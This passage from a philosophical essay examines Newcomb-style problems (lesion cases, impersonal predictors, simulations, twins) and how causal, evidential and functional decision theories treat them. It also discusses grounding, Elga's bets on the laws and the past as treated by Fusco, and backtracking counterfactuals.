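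In the usual story, the lesion affects desire, so by Eells's argument even EDT lets someone smoke once she notices her craving. Neal's next case, which we can call the rule lesion, blocks this argument. Everyone has an equally strong desire to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. When researchers randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain, both groups had the same cancer rate. Interviews show that smokers and abstainers have the same beliefs and desires. The lesion must therefore affect how people decide, by making them more likely to use a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

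The agent in this case has no craving to indicate that she has the lesion, so her choice itself is evidence about whether she has it, and EDT seems to imply that she should abstain. Neal would smoke. He asks whether anyone who noticed that people who seem rational get cancer more often than people who don't would try to avoid cancer by deciding badly.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed dismissed such a lesion as absurd. He argued that if a lesion makes people smoke, it should do so even among people who have never heard of the correlation, and CDT and EDT agree about what those people should do. Neal avoids the objection by stipulating that everyone knows about the correlation. Eells argued that a common cause could not affect which rule rational people use. Neal answers that careful people have been making mistakes about decision theory for decades, whichever side of the Newcomb debate is right.

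Next comes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. The predictor samples a population and fills every opaque box if most people one-box. Suppose participants know only that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. A participant who considers herself typical, and who starts out thinking the two figures equally likely, can work out how probable a full box is if she one-boxes:

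(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT assigns an expected value of $800,000 to one-boxing and $201,000 to two-boxing. But the boxes are either all full or all empty, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. One-boxing therefore can't be defended here on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer.

Neal thinks that most prisoners' dilemmas resemble this case. The partner's choice is no better evidence about the agent than about anyone else in their shared population, and the agent's own choice is only one more observation of how such people behave. Neal calculates that, with prizes of a thousand and a million, this one observation is still enough for EDT to recommend cooperating, unless the agent already knows as much as she would from watching about 1,000 similar people, half of whom cooperated.

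The series ends with a predictor who forecasts each person's choice by sorting people into categories. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor may have seen the church membership lists, or may own the restaurants, and is right 80% of the time. A participant doesn't know which facts the predictor used or which choice they indicate, so her own choice is evidence about the forecast.

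Neal gives the same argument for all these cases. The choice and the bad outcome are correlated because the agent is uncertain about something that causes both. If she knew exactly how they were connected, she would see that she should smoke or take both boxes, depending on the case. Since this is true however they are connected, she should do the same even when she doesn't know the connection.

Ahmed rejects the last step. Before an agent learns about the cause, her act is a sign of what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't, so he sees nothing wrong with her choosing differently once she knows. Neal responds by supposing that the agent with the rule lesion can pay for a test. He says EDT would have her pay and then smoke regardless of the result, which he considers clearly irrational.

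The calculation seems to go the other way. With the figures from the original lesion problem and a lesion in half the population, the agent's expected value is $990,000 if she skips the test and abstains. If she takes the test and then smokes, she can expect $11,000 or $991,000 with equal probability, which averages $501,000. Under EDT, she should refuse the test even if it is free, unless taking it is itself a good sign. This refusal is at least as odd as the behaviour Neal criticises.

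### What FDT should advise

Neal thinks FDT should recommend smoking in both lesion cases. Other people may share the agent's decision function, but she doesn't care whether they smoke. When only one instance of the function matters, choosing its output is equivalent to choosing an act.

FDT has more trouble with the predictor who uses categories, who has no model of the agent. If FDT recommends two-boxing, its followers end up as poor as CDT's, and FDT loses a main argument in its favour. If it recommends one-boxing, it must be because the people whose earlier choices the predictor studied had decision functions too, and the agent should imagine them choosing differently. Neal finds this "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

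How extravagant it is depends on how many of those people share her function. In the impersonal problem, a different output would reverse the forecast only if more than 30% of the population shared her function, since the proportion of one-boxers would have to move from 80% or 20% past 50%. But with Newcomb's usual prizes, an FDT agent needs to give a share that large a probability of only a little more than 0.001 for one-boxing to be the better choice. Neal's dilemma is therefore less sharp than it looks, though it does show that FDT's advice depends on a fact about strangers that she can hardly check.

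Neal's example of an election raises the same question. A voter is tolerant, a trait that inclines people towards the liberal candidate she supports, and conscientious, a trait that inclines people towards the conservative. Conscientious people differ from impulsive people in how they decide whether to vote, so her voting is a sign that other conscientious people will vote too, and most of them are conservatives. Under EDT she should therefore stay at home, which Neal considers bizarre.

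Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents "form successful voting coalitions". But if conscientious people all use the same function to decide whether to vote, and that function ignores their politics, FDT gives this voter the same advice as EDT. FDT can advise her differently only if the function takes a person's politics as an input and its output for liberals can change while its output for conservatives stays the same.

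Neal treats extremely accurate prediction separately. He thinks a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time only by simulating a person's thoughts in detail, and he assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. Someone facing the boxes then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. With a probability of one half for each, CDT favours one-boxing by

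½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

provided that the simulation cares what the real person gets.

This argument uses only causes that run forward in time. Neal concludes that FDT is superfluous where it seemed most clearly applicable. However, he leaves open whether a simulation could be too accurate to count as sorting by category and still not be conscious. The argument also doesn't apply to a programmer who proves what a program will return, because a proof is not another person the agent might be. It doesn't help with the twins either, because whichever twin the agent is, her act has no effect on the other's, and she gains $1,000 by defecting.

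### Where each definition changes its answer

The candidate definitions differ on when the outcome starts to depend on the choice. The table lists the cases in Neal's order, from the lesion that affects desire to the predictor who simulates thoughts.

| Definition | First case in which the outcome depends on the choice |
|---|---|
| Any common cause | lesion that affects desire |
| Learning the output changes the probability of the outcome | rule lesion, unless the agent already knows her rule |
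| The designer's choice of program changes the forecast | simulation |
| Two systems compute the same function | simulation, or the impersonal problem if enough people share the agent's function |
| Provable consequence | simulation, if PA can prove that it matches the agent |
| Logical variable in a graph | wherever the graph has a suitable arrow |
| Closest impossible worlds | wherever the ranking lets the outcome change |

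The rule lesion is most awkward for the definition in terms of learning. An agent who knew her own rule would have the evidence about cancer before she chose, just like someone who notices her craving. She would then learn nothing more about cancer from her output, so cancer would be independent of it. Whether cancer depends on her choice would vary with how well she knows herself, even though her body and the lesion are the same.

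An experimenter could distinguish the rule lesion from the simulator by assigning decision rules at random. People assigned the rule that recommends smoking would get cancer no more often than the others, while the simulator's forecasts would follow the assigned rules. If a predictor uses categories, changing one participant's rule would not change the forecast about her, but changing the rule for everyone in her category before the predictor collected any data could reverse it. Physical causation therefore separates the cases well, once we specify whose rule changes and when.

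### Does the function explain the behaviour?

The original definition treats a function's output as prior to the behaviour of the machines that compute it. One commenter in the discussion of Casper's definition thought this was backwards. They argued that a machine does what its physical makeup causes it to do, and we then find the function that describes its outputs, including those it would have given for other inputs. Another commenter replied that a brain implements a decision procedure, which is a mathematical function, and that this procedure determines what the body does. The first commenter accepted that a physical computation determines what the body does, but denied that the function does.

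The critic granted that a function can influence a machine in a loose sense. If someone asks a programmer for a squaring program, the idea of squaring helps to explain what the program prints. But most mathematical functions have no finite program, so nobody could build a machine from them. And evolution shaped the human brain gradually in a changing environment, so nobody built it to match a chosen function.

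The critic is right that a calculator's wiring determines which function it computes, since an engineer could rewire it to subtract. But the wiring does not determine the sum of 6288 and 1048. Once we know that a machine adds, the sum helps to explain the display, but not the other way around.

Unlike the calculator, an agent has not yet acted. If a function is just a set of inputs and outputs, her act today helps determine which function describes her. If she had two-boxed, a different function would have described her. This supposition is possible, and it is close to Kocurek's *de dicto* reading. But the old function would still describe the alien twin, so anyone who treats behaviour as prior to the function loses the link between the agent and her twin.

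The critic preferred to speak of causation between computations. The critic knew of no method for working out truth values from a graph of logical facts that was as powerful as Pearl's method for causal graphs, but thought the problem was easy for computations.

This is partly right, because each step of a program uses the results of earlier steps, which gives the dependence a direction. But two separate runs of the same program don't use each other's results. To change both runs, we would first need to know which runs count as the same computation.

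### Dependence without causes in metaphysics

Philosophers outside decision theory have long discussed dependence that is not causal. In the 1970s Jaegwon Kim gave the example of Xanthippe, who became a widow the moment her husband Socrates died in prison. This would have been so however far away she was, and no process had to travel from the prison to her. Kim denied that the death caused her widowhood, even though she would not have become a widow then if Socrates had not died then.

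A jailer who wants to spare Xanthippe from widowhood has a reason to let Socrates live. A sensible version of causal decision theory (CDT) must recognize this reason, so it has to count some consequences that follow from an act through such links but are not, strictly speaking, its effects. This extension is small, since the jailer would still cause the death that makes her a widow. Accepting it doesn't give him influence over a forecast made yesterday or a twin in another room.

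The case of the button that kills psychopaths is more like Xanthippe's case than like Newcomb's problem, because on Levinstein and Soares's preferred reading, an agent's decision partly constitutes her character.

Metaphysicians say that a fact is "grounded" in the more basic facts in virtue of which it holds. A standard example, due to Kit Fine, is the set whose only member is Socrates. Necessarily, the set exists if and only if Socrates does, but the set seems to exist because Socrates does, not the other way round. Grounding thus has a direction even where each fact implies the other. Logical implication could not provide that direction for the sum and the display.

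Jonathan Schaffer has modelled grounding with the same kind of equations used to model causation, and Alastair Wilson has argued that grounding is itself a kind of causation. If Wilson is right, whether subjunctive dependence is wider than causation depends partly on how widely we use the word "cause".

It is less clear that a sum can ground a display, since the display shows 7336 because of currents in a circuit. In Marc Lange's example, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children, without cutting any, because 3 does not divide 23, and she would fail however she handed them out. This suggests that mathematics can at least help explain a physical event. Similarly, any machine that adds correctly must show 7336 for this sum, whatever its circuits are like.

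But in an explanation of this kind, the sum explains each display, and neither display explains the other. For twins, it gives their acts a common explanation without giving either act any influence on the other. An FDT agent needs the further claim that she may deliberate as if she were choosing what explains both acts.

### Acts, laws and past states of the world

Some bets that Ahmed and the philosopher Adam Elga have used against CDT resemble the offer of $1,000,000 if the state of the universe a minute ago implied that the agent would raise her hand. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) sets out the argument of Elga's *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* and replies to it.

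The agent is highly confident that certain deterministic laws, *D*, are true. Let *H* be the claim that the initial conditions were such that, given *D*, she will raise her hand. She considers two offers:

- **The bet on the laws.** If she raises her hand, she wins a prize if *D* is true. If she keeps it down, she wins the same prize if *D* is false.
- **The bet on the past.** She gets $1,000,000 if *H* is true, whatever she does, and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down.

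Elga thinks the agent should raise her hand in the bet on the laws. In the bet on the past, she should keep her hand down under CDT, because she can't affect the initial conditions. Elga proved that no single way of supposing acts justifies both choices.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose she is certain of *D* and gives *H* a probability of one half. If *D* and *H* are both true, she raises her hand. So if she supposes that *H* is true and that she keeps her hand down, she must also suppose that *D* is false. The results depend on whether she holds the past or the laws fixed.

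| What she holds fixed | Bet on the laws: chance of winning | Bet on the past: expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The past | raise 0.5; keep down 0.5 | raise $500,000; keep down $501,000 |
| The laws | raise 1; keep down 0 | raise $1,000,000; keep down $1,000 |

If she holds the past fixed, she is equally willing to bet on or against laws she is certain of. If she holds the laws fixed, she bets sensibly on them but raises her hand in the bet on the past, which amounts to one-boxing.

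For the general proof, first suppose that she raises her hand. On that supposition, let *a* be the probability that *D* and *H* are both true, and *b* the probability that *H* is true and *D* false. Now suppose instead that she keeps it down. On that supposition, let *d* be the probability that *H* is true and *D* false, and *f* the probability that both are false. The combinations that *D* rules out get probability zero.

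1. She prefers to raise her hand in the bet on the laws only if *a* > *d* + *f*.
2. She prefers to keep it down in the bet on the past, however small the extra prize, only if *d* ≥ *a* + *b*.
3. Together these give *d* > *d* + *f* + *b*, which is impossible because probabilities are never negative.

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it counts against CDT, because the proof assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities for both calculations. As an agent deliberates, she becomes more confident about what she will do, and therefore about what a good predictor foresaw. Different prizes can shift her probabilities differently, even if she starts from the same beliefs.

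In Fusco's example, the agent lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted she would go. She is 75% sure it predicted she would stay, so staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75. As she leans towards staying, she becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken, so she stays.

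Suppose instead that a predictor paid $20 into her account if the forecast was that she would stay, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Going is better by $5 whatever she believes, so she goes. If she faces both arrangements at once, their combined payoffs no longer form a Newcomb problem.

Fusco's example shows that someone can make different choices from the same starting point. But a change in probabilities does not by itself justify the bet on the laws. In the simplified example, if the past is fixed, the agent wins that bet exactly when *H* is true, whichever act she chooses, so neither act is better however confident she becomes about *H*. To prefer raising her hand, she also needs a reason to hold the laws fixed when she supposes that she keeps it down.

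### Letting the past vary

Holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary produces a backtracking counterfactual. Terence Horgan defended this kind of reasoning for Newcomb's problem in 1981. He accepted that we usually hold the past fixed when we ask what would have happened, but argued that an agent facing a reliable predictor should compare worlds in which the forecast is right, because she is almost certain that it is. On this reasoning, if she two-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it. By 1985 he regarded the dispute with two-boxers as a stalemate.

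Backtracking covers both the bets about laws and Newcomb's problem without a variable for any function, so neither needs a new relation. But it is hard to know how much of the past to change. With the rule lesion, an agent who supposes that she abstained might reason that she would have used a different rule, and so probably would not have had the lesion. To smoke in this case and one-box in Newcomb's problem, she must let the past vary where it affects the forecast and keep it fixed where it affects her health. Horgan's standard of preserving a reliable match does not require this, and it did not help rank impossible worlds either.

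Backtracking also fails to link the agent's act to her alien twin's. If she had cooperated instead of defecting, her own past would have been different, perhaps in some earlier thought or the state of a few neurons. That difference need not alter the past of a twin with whom she shares no recent history. We could suppose a change in the early universe that makes both of them cooperate, but we could as easily suppose one that makes only one of them cooperate. To link the two acts, she has to suppose that the function they share returned something else. Of the cases considered here, cooperation with an unrelated twin most clearly needs a relation beyond causation, common causes and backtracking.
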